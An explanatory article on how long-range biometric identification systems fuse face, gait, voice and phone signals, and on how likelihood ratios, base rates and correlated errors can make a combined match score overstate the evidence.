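# Combining weak identification signals and the false confidence it can produce

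## Match scores, likelihood ratios and base rates

Biometric recognition means telling people apart by measurements of their bodies or behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. One measurement can be enough with a good photograph, but often isn't at long range or in bad light. Designers then combine several weak sources of evidence, sometimes adding records unrelated to the body, such as a phone's location. Each source is a *signal*, and combining their outputs into one score or decision is *fusion*. Fusion helps most when the signals go wrong on different people, but if they tend to go wrong on the same people, the combined score can look like far stronger evidence than it is.

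Suppose a camera on a mast films a man crossing a road half a kilometre away. His face is small in the image and blurred by warm air, and face recognition software finds only a weak resemblance to the stored photograph of a wanted man. A gait program, which compares ways of walking, also finds a weak resemblance. Ten minutes earlier, a phone that the wanted man once used had connected to a nearby antenna. Fusion software combines the three results into a single number, 97, and displays it on the operator's screen.

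The case is fictional, but most of its parts exist. In *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025) describe FarSight, a system that combines face, gait and body shape (but not phone data) in video from up to 1,000 metres away. They tested it on recordings from a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, in which faces have as few as 15 pixels between the pupils.

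In *verification*, the operator wants to know whether the man in a video is X, and the software compares him with X alone. In *identification*, the operator wants to know who the man is, and the software compares him with everyone in a database. The search is closed-set if the database is known to contain the right person and open-set if it may not. Liu and colleagues measured FarSight on each of these tasks separately. Separate measurements are useful because every comparison in a search is another chance to make a mistake, so software that rarely errs in one comparison can still err often over a million of them.

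The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) describes two settings that govern a face recognition search: how many candidates the software returns, and how similar a stored face must be to make the list. With no minimum similarity, the software always returns somebody. Investigative searches in effect have no minimum because a human reviews the list afterwards, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), a test report from the US standards institute NIST.

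### What a similarity score measures

Recognition software reduces each image to a template, typically a list of several hundred numbers, and compares two templates by calculating a *similarity score*. A common measure is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Some systems show the score as a percentage, others as a number between zero and 1,000.

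People easily mistake a match percentage for a probability. Robert Dillon is suing the Florida city of Jacksonville Beach, among others, over his arrest on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for him by the ACLU, quotes the lead officer's note that photographs of the suspect "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The officer put the same sentence into the warrant application. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the town; the authorities later dropped the charges. This is one party's account, but the complaint is right that a 93% score does not mean a 93% chance that the candidate is the suspect.

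A face recognition match score is not necessarily a probability, even when it is written as a percentage. SAFR, which makes such software, labels scores of 93 to 100% "Close match but not certain enough to unlock the door" in its help page *How do I interpret the % match*, and its scale continues past 100%. An expert's statement published by NACDL (2019), the American association of criminal defence lawyers, gives two examples of how police systems present scores: "Match 96.03%", and the whole number 535 out of an unknown total.

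These scales are not tied to how often a match is right. If a vendor squared every score, 0.93 would become 0.86, but the rankings would stay the same and no candidate would be any less likely to be the right one. Even a better rescaling would not be enough, because the chance of being right also depends on where the pairs come from. Pairs that score 93 may nearly all be genuine when they come from travellers showing their own passports. In searches of a database like Florida's FACES, which held over 38.5 million images in 2022 according to the complaint, nearly all the pairs with that score may be strangers who look alike.

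Researchers sometimes rescale match scores to make them more informative. *TransFIRA+* (2026), a study of face and body recognition, expresses face and body scores as the number of standard deviations above the average score for non-matching pairs. A score of 3 means that two images scored three standard deviations higher than the average pair of images of different people. This scale doesn't show how high genuine pairs usually score, which is also needed to interpret a match score.

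### From scores to likelihood ratios

To supply both halves, testers run the software on pairs of samples that they know come from the same person (genuine comparisons) or from two different people (impostor comparisons). They choose a threshold and count any score above it as a match. The *false match rate* is the share of impostor comparisons that the software wrongly accepts at that threshold, and the miss rate is the share of genuine comparisons that it wrongly rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the miss rate.

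Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, ran such a test on a commercial system that forensic laboratories use, with images of 4,991 computer-generated people. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 the system missed 17.1% of genuine pairs in imitation CCTV stills and 44.0% in simulated video. From these two rates follows the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect is the right person than if someone else is:

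likelihood ratio = P(evidence | right person) ÷ P(evidence | someone else)

The vertical bar means "given". The ratio for a match is 0.829 ÷ 0.001, or 829, on a CCTV still and 560 on video. For a failure to match on video, it is 0.440 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.44. Such a failure is only about 2.3 times as probable with a stranger as with the right person, so it does little to rule anyone out.

The denominator depends on who the "someone else" is. Geradts drew the impostor pairs from people of the same ancestry and gender. If the test had also paired men with women, the software would presumably have rejected more impostor pairs at the same threshold, and the false match rate would have been lower. A match would then have looked like stronger evidence than it is against a suspect who at least resembles the person in the picture.

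A bare "match" also discards information, because it treats a score just over the threshold the same as one far above it. Forensic laboratories try to give each score its own likelihood ratio by comparing how often genuine and impostor pairs produce a similar score. Geradts did this with logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a smooth curve to cases with known answers. But as *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) explains, a full likelihood ratio weighs similarity against typicality, meaning how common the observed features are in the population, and a ratio based on a similarity score alone can't be interpreted that way. Two faces that share a rare feature can get the same score as two that share only ordinary ones, though the first pair is better evidence.

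Whatever the method, its output needs *calibration*, which is agreement between stated strength and what happens. Cases given a probability of 90% should turn out true 90% of the time. According to Geradts, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 should mean that the score is 1,000 times more probable if the images show the same person than if they do not, and this should hold for the individual case as well as on average. It is hard to achieve for the individual case. In the simulated video, Indonesian faces had about 2.5 times the average false match rate (with a wide margin of error, from 1.4 to 3.7). If their miss rate was average, the likelihood ratio for a match with one of these faces drops from 560 to about 220, and an operator who sees only the word "match" cannot detect the difference.

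### Base rates and the prosecutor's fallacy

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. The chance that the man in the video is the wanted man depends on one more thing, the *base rate*: how common the right person is among those considered, before the evidence counts. Bayes' rule joins the two, and it is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false (a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1):

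posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. If exactly one of a million candidates is the person in a video, the prior odds that a candidate drawn at random is that person are 1 to 999,999. If software then compares this candidate with the video and the result has a well-calibrated likelihood ratio of 1,000, the posterior odds are 1,000 times higher, or about 1 to 1,000. The chance that this candidate is the right person is therefore still only about 1 in 1,000.

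Counting heads gives the same answer. With a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 and no misses, about 1,000 of the 999,999 wrong candidates would match too, and the right person is one face in that crowd. The evidence has done a great deal of work, since it has removed 999 of every 1,000 wrong candidates. There were just very many of them to begin with. The same ratio of 1,000 leads to very different places from different starting points:

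| Candidates, exactly one of them right | Chance before the match | Chance after the match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 99.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

If the right person may not be among the candidates at all, every figure in the last column goes down.

This arithmetic is a practical problem for operators of large databases. Grother and colleagues calculated that, with 12 million people enrolled, the false match rate per comparison has to be about 1 in 5 billion to keep false candidates to about 1 in 400 searches for people who are not enrolled. The best algorithms of 2021 could reach that rate with good mugshots. With distant video, however, the system that Geradts tested missed 44% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and any stricter threshold would miss more.

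Leaving out the base rate produces a well-known error, the *prosecutor's fallacy*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), blood at a crime scene matches the defendant's. An expert testifies that an unrelated person would have a 5% chance of matching by coincidence, and a listener concludes that the defendant is 95% likely to be the source. The listener has mistaken the chance of a match given that he is not the source for the chance that he is not the source given a match. If the other evidence made him 1% likely to be the source before the match, the match raises that to about 17%.

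*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) restates the error for experts who report likelihood ratios. The error is to read the ratio as the posterior odds, which amounts to assuming prior odds of 1 to 1. In a murder case that Cuellar adapts from a real one, police found a zipper pull tab in the defendant's backyard that was consistent with the victim's jacket. Manufacturers had made 5 million zippers of that kind for the state, and Cuellar guesses that there were 500 million tabs of other kinds. The likelihood ratio is then 101, and a prosecutor who reads it as odds of 101 to 1 has a strong case. But only one of some 505 million tabs is the victim's, so the posterior odds that the police found that one are about 1 to 5 million. A larger guess than 500 million would raise the ratio and lower the prior odds by the same factor, so the posterior odds do not depend on the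 guess in this example, although Cuellar worries that they may. They do depend on the premise that the tab in the yard was no more likely than any other tab in the state to be the victim's, and other evidence against the defendant would change that.

The opposite mistake is to call such a match worthless. In a town of 10,000 people, about 500 would fit the 5% blood match, so it raises the chance that a matching suspect is the source from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500. A defence lawyer may argue that 1 in 500 amounts to nothing, but this ignores the twentyfold increase. Even a correct posterior gives only the probability that the blood or face is the suspect's, not the probability that the suspect committed the crime.

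### More than one signal

Surveillance usually involves weak evidence and a low base rate. Fusing signals is appealing because three might raise the odds far enough when one cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple example in which a hair-colour match has a likelihood ratio of 40 and a DNA match has a likelihood ratio of 200. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the posterior odds are 40 × 200 ÷ 1,000, or 8 to 1.

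This multiplication is the *product rule*, and it depends on *conditional independence*: once it is fixed whether the person is the right one, one signal's result says nothing about another's. Writing E₁ and E₂ for the two results and H for the hypothesis that this is the right person, the condition is

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

and the same must hold when H is false. Face and gait scores may well rise and fall together over a whole test, since both tend to be high for genuine pairs and low for impostors. That does no harm. The condition concerns what remains when one looks at genuine pairs alone, and then at impostor pairs alone.

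Where independence holds, the logarithms of the likelihood ratios add, and each signal contributes the same amount regardless of the others. In base 10, the prior odds start at −3, the hair match adds 1.6 and the DNA match adds 2.3. The sum is 0.9, which corresponds to posterior odds of about 8 to 1.

Back at the road, suppose that the weak face match has a likelihood ratio of 100, the gait match 10 and the phone 100. The logarithms 2, 1 and 2 add up to 5, a combined ratio of 100,000. Against a million candidates that makes odds of 1 to 10, and against a thousand it makes 100 to 1, which many people would act on. But the same few seconds of blurred video produced both the face result and the gait result. What holds in every case, independent or not, is

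combined ratio = ratio of the face match × ratio of the gait match, given the face match

and the second factor need not be 10. To find it, a tester would have to take strangers whose faces had already passed for the wanted man's and see how often their walk passed as well. If that happens more often than among strangers in general, and the right man's walk passes as often as before, the factor is below 10. It could be as low as 1, and then the gait match adds nothing.

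Smit, Lagnado and colleagues (2016) explain in *Using Bayesian networks to guide the assessment of new evidence* that an expert assessing one item of evidence needs only two probabilities. For several items that may depend on one another, the expert needs the probability of all of them together under each hypothesis, which requires a model of how they are connected. Cuellar raises the same issue for courts that hear several experts, each with a likelihood ratio, and leaves open whether the court should treat them as independent. A system that prints a single score of 97 already relies on an answer to that question. When can such a system multiply its likelihood ratios, and what goes wrong if it multiplies them when it shouldn't?

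## What correlated errors do to combined evidence

Suppose software compares the same blurred face with the same photograph twice and gets a likelihood ratio of 100 each time. The product rule gives a combined ratio of 10,000, but the correct ratio is still 100 because the second comparison adds no information. Real signals rarely overlap so completely. Face and gait scores from one video overlap in part, and in a simple model we can calculate exactly how much of the product remains after accounting for the overlap.

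### The inflation factor

In the model, k signals each produce a score. Among strangers, each score follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For the right person, the standard deviation is the same but the average is d. Every pair of signals has the same *correlation* ρ, which is 0 if their scores don't tend to rise and fall together and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion. This correlation is calculated among strangers only, and the model assumes it is the same for the right person.

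For one signal with score s, dividing the height of one bell curve by the height of the other gives the natural logarithm (ln) of the likelihood ratio:

ln(likelihood ratio) = d × (s − d/2)

A score halfway between the two averages gives zero, so it favours neither side. The product rule adds up these logarithms. If S is the sum of the k scores, the total is

product rule: d × (S − kd/2)

For the exact answer, it helps to notice that S contains all the useful information. The gaps between the scores (a face score higher than the gait score, say) vary in the same way for strangers and for the right person, so they are no help in telling the two apart. S itself follows a bell curve with an average of 0 for strangers and kd for the right person, and only the width of this curve depends on the correlation. The variance of a sum, which is the square of its standard deviation, consists of the k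 separate variances plus a term ρ for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of signals:

variance of S = k + k(k − 1)ρ = k × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The log likelihood ratio for a bell curve of any width is the distance between the two averages, times the distance of the score from their midpoint, divided by the variance. Here that makes

exact: kd × (S − kd/2) ÷ (k × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]) = d × (S − kd/2) ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

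The product rule therefore overstates the log likelihood ratio by a factor of exactly 1 + (k − 1)ρ, called the *inflation factor*. For two identical comparisons, k is 2 and ρ is 1, so the factor is 2. Halving the logarithm of 10,000 gives the logarithm of 100, which is the correct value.

In an example with four signals, the right person's average on each is two standard deviations above the strangers' average, and a candidate scores 2.5 on each. Each log ratio is 2 × 1.5 = 3, a likelihood ratio of about 20, so the product rule gives 20⁴, or 160,000. If the correlation is 0.5, the inflation factor is 2.5 and the correct ratio is about 121. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, the product rule gives a chance of about 94% that the candidate is the right person, when the correct chance is about 1.2%.

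The difference comes from how often strangers reach the candidate's total score of 10 across the four signals. If the signals were independent, the strangers' totals would have a standard deviation of 2, and about 1 stranger in 3.5 million would reach 10. With a correlation of 0.5, a stranger who scores high on one signal is more likely to score high on the other three, so the standard deviation rises to about 3.2 and about 1 in 1,300 reaches 10.

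Much smaller correlations still matter. At ρ = 0.1, the four signals are worth about 10,000 rather than 160,000, and the 94% becomes 50%. Because the factor acts on the logarithm, the overstatement grows with the apparent strength of the evidence. Two signals with ratios of 2 each can't mislead anyone very much. Correlation can also overstate the evidence against a match. Four low scores that seem to count against a man by 160,000 to 1 may do so by only 121 to 1.

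### Why accuracy tests miss the fault

In this model the inflation factor is the same for every candidate. Dividing all the log ratios by 2.5 changes the stated strength of every match but keeps the candidates in the same order, so the product rule finds the best candidate as reliably as the exact calculation.

This makes the fault easy to overlook, because the usual tests of recognition software depend only on the order of the scores. A tester may count how often the right person comes top of the list, or measure the miss rate at the threshold that gives a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Neither result depends on whether the software labels that threshold 121 or 160,000. A fused system can therefore be more accurate than any of its signals alone while its stated likelihood ratios are wrong by a factor of a thousand, and only a calibration test would reveal the error.

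### The effective number of signals

Another way to express the same result is to say that k correlated signals are worth

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. This is their *effective number*. The four signals in the example are worth 1.6, and 20 to the power 1.6 is 121. As k grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ:

| Signals | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
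| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.25 |

If signals each have a likelihood ratio of 20 and there is a correlation of 0.5 between them, their combined ratio stays below 400, the value for two independent signals, no matter how many are added. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, the chance of having the right person therefore stays below 4%. The product rule, which treats the signals as independent, gives ten of them a combined ratio of about 10 trillion, when it should be about 230.

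The formula comes from survey research. Interviewing twenty people in one village is cheaper than interviewing twenty scattered across a country, but neighbours resemble one another, so their answers are less informative. According to a handbook chapter from the UN Statistics Division, the statistician Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" in 1965. It is the ratio of an estimate's variance in a clustered survey to its variance in a simple random sample of the same size. *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish, 1975) gives the expression 1 + (n − 1)ρ for n people in a cluster, which is derived like the variance of S above. With a correlation of only 0.05, twenty neighbours provide about as much information as ten people sampled independently.

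In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) applied the idea to decisions that rest on several sources of information, such as experts who each estimate the same quantity. They showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low". A follow-up article, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), tried to give some intuition for what its subtitle called a surprising result.

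Such a ceiling can appear without bell curves, whenever several tests detect the same intermediate fact. In *Measuring evidential phenomena for complex reasoning patterns about a mass of evidence*, Juchli, Taroni and Aitken (2025) give the example of a cow that may be pregnant. A blood test and a urine test both check for the hormone progesterone, and each makes its own errors. With the paper's illustrative probabilities, either test alone has a base-10 log likelihood ratio of 1.69, or a ratio of about 50. Adding the two gives 3.38, or about 2,450, but the correct total is 1.99, or about 98. The ceiling is 2.00 because knowing for certain that the hormone was present would provide only that much evidence of pregnancy. A scan checks for the foetus instead, so it adds its full 2.00.

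### Majority votes

A system can also combine decisions rather than scores, by counting each signal as a vote for "match" or "no match" and following the majority. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not, and they vote independently, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as voters are added.

Correlated errors weaken this argument as they weaken the product rule. Some of the clearest measurements come from panels of language models, because researchers can ask every model the same thousand questions and check the answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By Kish's formula,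 the nine votes were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. In a simulation with independent voters who had the same individual error rates, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Kohli's simulation attributed only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall to some questions being harder than others, which makes everyone's errors coincide (13.5% when the questions were sorted more finely by difficulty).

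Several signals that all point at one man are most like a unanimous vote. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, or odds of 10 to 1. Nine independent voters of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time, or 10,000 to 1. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. The correlation between face and gait programs may be quite different from that between language models and would have to be measured, but the same arithmetic applies.

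A correlated majority can also outvote a member that is right. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about pictures, five of them from a single family, and estimated that the 17 were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions in one test, the most accurate model was right and the majority outvoted it. Giving each family one vote raised accuracy on those questions by 26 percentage points but lowered it by 1.5 points on a much larger group of easy ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled. A variant that gave better families more weight improved overall accuracy by about half a point.

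The effective number of votes also depends on what the votes are used for. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 models were worth about two votes (1.97 to 2.23) when only right and wrong answers counted. The same answers were worth 2.3 to 3.75 human opinions for estimating how people's views are spread, and 4.2 to 6.5 by a measure of how varied the models' errors are. Variety is therefore a poor substitute for accuracy. Li and colleagues constructed a panel of four whose variety rose by 14% while its error rose by 25%. Members that add something new can still help. In small panels of the most accurate models, replacing one or two strong but redundant members with models ranked 15th or lower made the panels slightly more accurate.

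### High scores that occur together

So far a single number, ρ, has described the dependence. That is enough for normal distributions, but not in general. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, warned financial risk managers that several common beliefs about correlation hold for normal distributions and their close relatives but fail elsewhere. Two scores can have zero correlation and still depend on each other. For example, if the noise in both occasionally becomes much larger at the same time, their extreme values will tend to coincide, even if each goes up or down independently of the other.

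Identification is especially exposed to this problem. An average correlation over millions of pairs of strangers mostly reflects ordinary scores, which no operator will ever see. What matters is whether the rare stranger with a very high face score also tends to have a very high gait score. Statisticians call this *tail dependence*. To measure it, replace each score by its rank among strangers, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and write U and V for the two ranks. The coefficient of upper tail dependence is the limit of

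P(V > q | U > q)

as q approaches 1. It is close to 1 if extreme scores nearly always come together, and 0 if, far enough out, a high score on one signal makes a high score on the other no longer likely. *Copula Based Fusion of Clinical and Genomic Machine Learning Risk Scores* (2025) uses the coefficient to find out whether patients with an extreme clinical risk of breast cancer also have an extreme score on a genetic test.

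The consequences can be large. Suppose a search covers a million strangers, and the face and gait programs each have a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. About 1,000 strangers pass on their faces. The number who also pass on their walk depends on how the two scores vary together. Lecture notes from KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, describe several standard *copulas*, formulas for how two quantities vary together, whatever the distribution of each. The results below are for three of these copulas and for independence. In each of the three, a stranger with a higher face score than another also has the higher gait score two times out of three, so the overall dependence is identical by this measure.

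| Relation between face and gait scores among strangers | Strangers who pass both, out of a million |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 |
| Dependent mainly among low scores (Clayton copula) | 2 |
| Dependent as in bell curves with ρ = 0.5 (Gaussian copula) | 54 |
| Dependent mainly among high scores (Gumbel copula) | 413 |

The product rule's estimate of false matches is nearly correct in the second row, even though the scores are clearly dependent, but it is off by a factor of about 400 in the last row.

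A stricter threshold helps in only some of these cases. If each program has a false match rate of 1 in a million, a stranger who passes on his face has about a 0.45% chance of also passing on his walk under the Gaussian copula, down from 5.4% at the looser threshold. This chance approaches zero as the threshold tightens, so bell curves have no tail dependence unless the correlation is perfect. Under the Gumbel copula, the chance stays at about 41% however strict the threshold. Its tail dependence coefficient is 2 − 2^(1/θ), where θ sets the strength of the dependence and is 1.5 here. The inflation factor assumes bell curves, so a designer who measures a correlation of 0.5 and corrects for it may still state far too high a ratio for the top candidates.

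### When multiplying understates the evidence

If ρ is negative, the inflation factor is below 1 and the product is too small. Two signals with ratios of 20 and a correlation of −0.3 are equivalent to about 2.9 independent ones, so their combined ratio is about 5,200 rather than 400. A stranger who scores high on one signal by chance tends to score low on the other, so fewer strangers score high on both than if the signals were independent. Many signals cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with one another. With four signals, for example, the correlations cannot all be below −1/3, because the variance of the signals' sum would then be negative.

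When two signals differ in quality, correlated errors can make the weaker one more useful. Suppose the right person's average score is 2 standard deviations above the strangers' average for face but only 0.5 above it for gait, and the errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.8. The gait score is nearly useless on its own, but because it shares most of its noise with the face score, it helps estimate how much of a high face score is noise.

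Two candidates both have a face score of 2.5, a ratio of about 20. The first has a neutral gait score of 0.25, which leaves the product at 20. The exact ratio is about 790, because the noise that raises scores is evidently absent here. The second has a gait score of 2, which raises the product to 48. His exact ratio is only about 3.7, because the high gait score suggests that noise has raised his face score as well. The product rule therefore ranks the two candidates in the wrong order. An accuracy test might detect this error, but it would not detect the uniform inflation of four equal signals.

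In *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, Mortera and Thompson (2025) analyse forensic DNA evidence in a hypothetical murder modelled on a real one in California. The defendant says that the killer was Samoan, and an unknown person has left blood at the scene. A laboratory has examined six places in that person's DNA, known as markers. Multiplying the markers' likelihood ratios makes the profile 163 times more probable if it came from a Samoan than if it came from someone of Hispanic, Caucasian or African-American origin, while the exact calculation gives 302.

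The markers depend on one another because nobody knows which of the other populations the alternative person belongs to. Each marker's ratio is an average over the three populations, so multiplying six such ratios treats the alternative person as if they could be Hispanic at one marker and African-American at the next. This mixture explains the profile better than a person from a single population can, so the product rule overstates the case for the alternative. With another profile the error could go the other way, and Mortera and Thompson note that ignoring this dependence can make evidence look either more or less incriminating. Here the correction is less than twofold, far smaller than the thousandfold inflation of the four signals at a correlation of 0.5.

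Designers who try to avoid double counting can also overcorrect. In an experiment by Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*), two sources each issue three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report is right 65% of the time. If a source's reports err independently, three that agree are worth three reports. They are worth 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and a single report only at 1. (The formula for normally distributed reports gives 1.88 at 0.3 and 1.36 at 0.6, which is slightly too high for yes-or-no reports.) A common remedy is to count each source once, which discards evidence unless the correlation is 1. Shao and colleagues gave language models this instruction in 744 cases where the reports were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost perfectly every time, and their answers were on average further from the correct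 probability than without it.

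## How identification systems combine face, gait, voice and phone data

Many fusion programs average the scores from different signals, or learn from examples how much weight to give each signal, instead of multiplying likelihood ratios. FarSight combines face, gait and body shape into a fused score to recognise people at long range. It grew out of BRIAR, a 48-month programme that IARPA began in November 2021 to recognise people from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air and from watchtowers and drones. IARPA's fact sheet, *BRIAR* (2025), lists counterterrorism, border security and the protection of military forces among the programme's intended uses.

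### From a video clip to a fused score

Suppose FarSight receives the clip of the man crossing the road. A detector marks the bodies and faces in each frame and pairs each face with a body. It sometimes mistakes a traffic cone for a person, so FarSight keeps a detection only if a second detector also finds a body there. A tracker then links the detections from frame to frame into a *track*, which should show only one person. Trackers can swap the tracks of two people who cross paths, and FarSight reduces these swaps by comparing each new detection with stored image features of the people already in view. If a swap still happens, all three recognition models use footage of the wrong man.

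Accuracy tests can hide detection failures by leaving out people the detector missed. *TransFIRA+* counts those people in a test that combines face and body data from security video. In one dataset, half the tracks have faces less than about 16 pixels high.

Next, a restoration program removes some of the blur from the face images. In one test by Liu and colleagues, the face model then accepted 64.1% of genuine pairs, up from 62.9%, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Three separate models turn the track into a face template of 512 numbers plus a quality score, a gait template of 8,192 numbers and a body shape template of 2,048. FarSight compares each template with the corresponding templates of everyone in the *gallery*, the database of enrolled people. A gallery of 883 people gives a table with 883 rows and three columns of similarity scores.

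The columns use different scales. A similarity of 0.4 might be rare between two strangers' faces but common between their walks, so the software has to convert the scores to the same scale, a step called *normalisation*. Fusion then reduces each row to one number, and a threshold determines whether the best candidate counts as a match. Liu and colleagues published examples with thresholds of 0.79 for verification and 1.16 for open-set search. The second is above 1, so it can't be a probability.

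The system would add a voice score at the fusion step, as a fourth column. A camera half a kilometre away records no usable speech, so the operator would need another recording, such as an intercepted call, and a program to compare it with the wanted man's stored voice. Someone would also have to establish that the caller is the man on the road, because otherwise the fused score could combine evidence about two different people.

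This problem disappears when one device records everything. *Adaptive Multimodal Person Recognition* (2025) combined face, voice and body motion in CANDOR, a collection of recorded video conversations. The system identified the right person 99.11% of the time from face and voice, and 99.51% when body motion was added. But in *Flexibility Has a Price* (2026), a study of systems that let users log in with several biometrics, combining face and speech worked no better than face alone.

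Phone location data has no biometric template. A record shows only that a device connected to an antenna, so its likelihood ratio depends on how often the wanted man carries that phone and how likely it is that someone else had it. A designer could include this ratio at the fusion step. Alternatively, the system could change the prior odds at the start by using phone records to limit the gallery to people whose phones were nearby. A system that did both would count the same record twice. FarSight and the other video systems below do not use phone data.

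### Methods of fusion

The simplest method is to normalise and average. A common normalisation is the z-score, (s − μ) ÷ σ, where s is the score and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of that model's scores. *Quality-Based Conditional Processing in Multi-Biometrics* (2022) uses another, which squeezes every score into the range from 0 to 1:

normalised score = 0.5 × {tanh[0.01 × (s − μ) ÷ σ] + 1}

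Here μ and σ come from genuine pairs only. The tanh function is S-shaped and flattens out at both ends, so one extreme score can't dominate the average. An average genuine pair gets 0.5, and a pair one standard deviation above that gets 0.505. Averaging doesn't require the signals to be independent, but only because the average doesn't measure how strong the evidence is.

A second method estimates how common each score is among genuine pairs (the density g) and among impostor pairs (the density h). It then multiplies the ratios:

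likelihood ratio = [g₁(s₁) ÷ h₁(s₁)] × [g₂(s₂) ÷ h₂(s₂)] × …

This is the product rule, the only method described here that assumes conditional independence outright. Its result has the form of a likelihood ratio, and is a true likelihood ratio if the assumption holds and the probability densities are correct.

To avoid the assumption, a designer can estimate how common each *combination* of scores is:

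likelihood ratio = g(s₁, s₂) ÷ h(s₁, s₂)

If both joint densities are correct, no other rule achieves a lower miss rate at the same false match rate, a result known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The densities are hard to estimate because very few strangers score high on several signals at once, and those cases matter most. In *Likelihood Ratio-Based Biometric Score Fusion*, Nandakumar, Chen and colleagues (2008) modelled each joint density as a *Gaussian mixture*, a sum of several bell-shaped distributions. A distribution stretched along the diagonal represents scores that rise and fall together. The method performed consistently well against common alternatives on three databases.

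Copulas are another way to build a joint density, and they separate the dependence from everything else:

ln(likelihood ratio) = ln(ratio₁) + ln(ratio₂) + ln(c_genuine ÷ c_impostor)

The first two terms are the product rule. The third compares the likelihood of this combination of scores under the copula for genuine pairs with its likelihood under the copula for impostor pairs, and it is zero if the signals are independent in both groups. The designer must still choose the copulas, and in the earlier example of a million strangers that choice alone changed the number of false matches about 200-fold. A joint model therefore replaces the assumption of independence with an assumption about how extreme scores occur together, which is an improvement only if someone has checked the new assumption.

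Logistic regression avoids densities altogether. It fits a weighted sum directly to pairs with known answers:

ln(odds that the pair is genuine) = b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + …

Logistic regression fits all the weights together, so they account for overlap between the signals. In the earlier example of four equal signals with a correlation of 0.5, the product rule gives each score a weight of 2, while logistic regression with enough data would give each a weight of 0.8. For the strong face score and weak gait score that shared most of their noise, it would give the face a weight of about 4.4 and the gait about −3.1, correctly treating a high gait score as a sign of noise.

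A weighted sum is exactly right in those examples because the scores follow bell curves whose widths and correlations are the same for genuine and impostor pairs. It can't represent scores that become dependent only at the extremes. The constant b₀ also depends on the share of genuine pairs in the training data. If that data contains 99 impostor pairs for every genuine one, the fitted odds are 1/99 of the likelihood ratio, and the designer has to correct for this.

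All these methods use the same weights for a sharp face as for a smudge, unless the designer builds in a measure of quality. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *A Quality-Guided Mixture of Score-Fusion Experts Framework for Human Recognition*, trained a program to estimate quality, and this is the method that FarSight uses. No human had to label the images. The researchers searched a training gallery with each image, noted the rank r at which the right person appeared, and used the rank to set a target:

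target quality = (δ − r) ÷ (δ − 1), or 0 if r is greater than δ

For BRIAR they set δ to 20, so first place gives a quality of 1, tenth place about 0.53, and twentieth place or lower 0. Two small neural networks, called experts, each combine the face, gait and body scores in their own way, and the estimated quality w mixes their outputs:

fused score = w × first expert + (1 − w) × second expert

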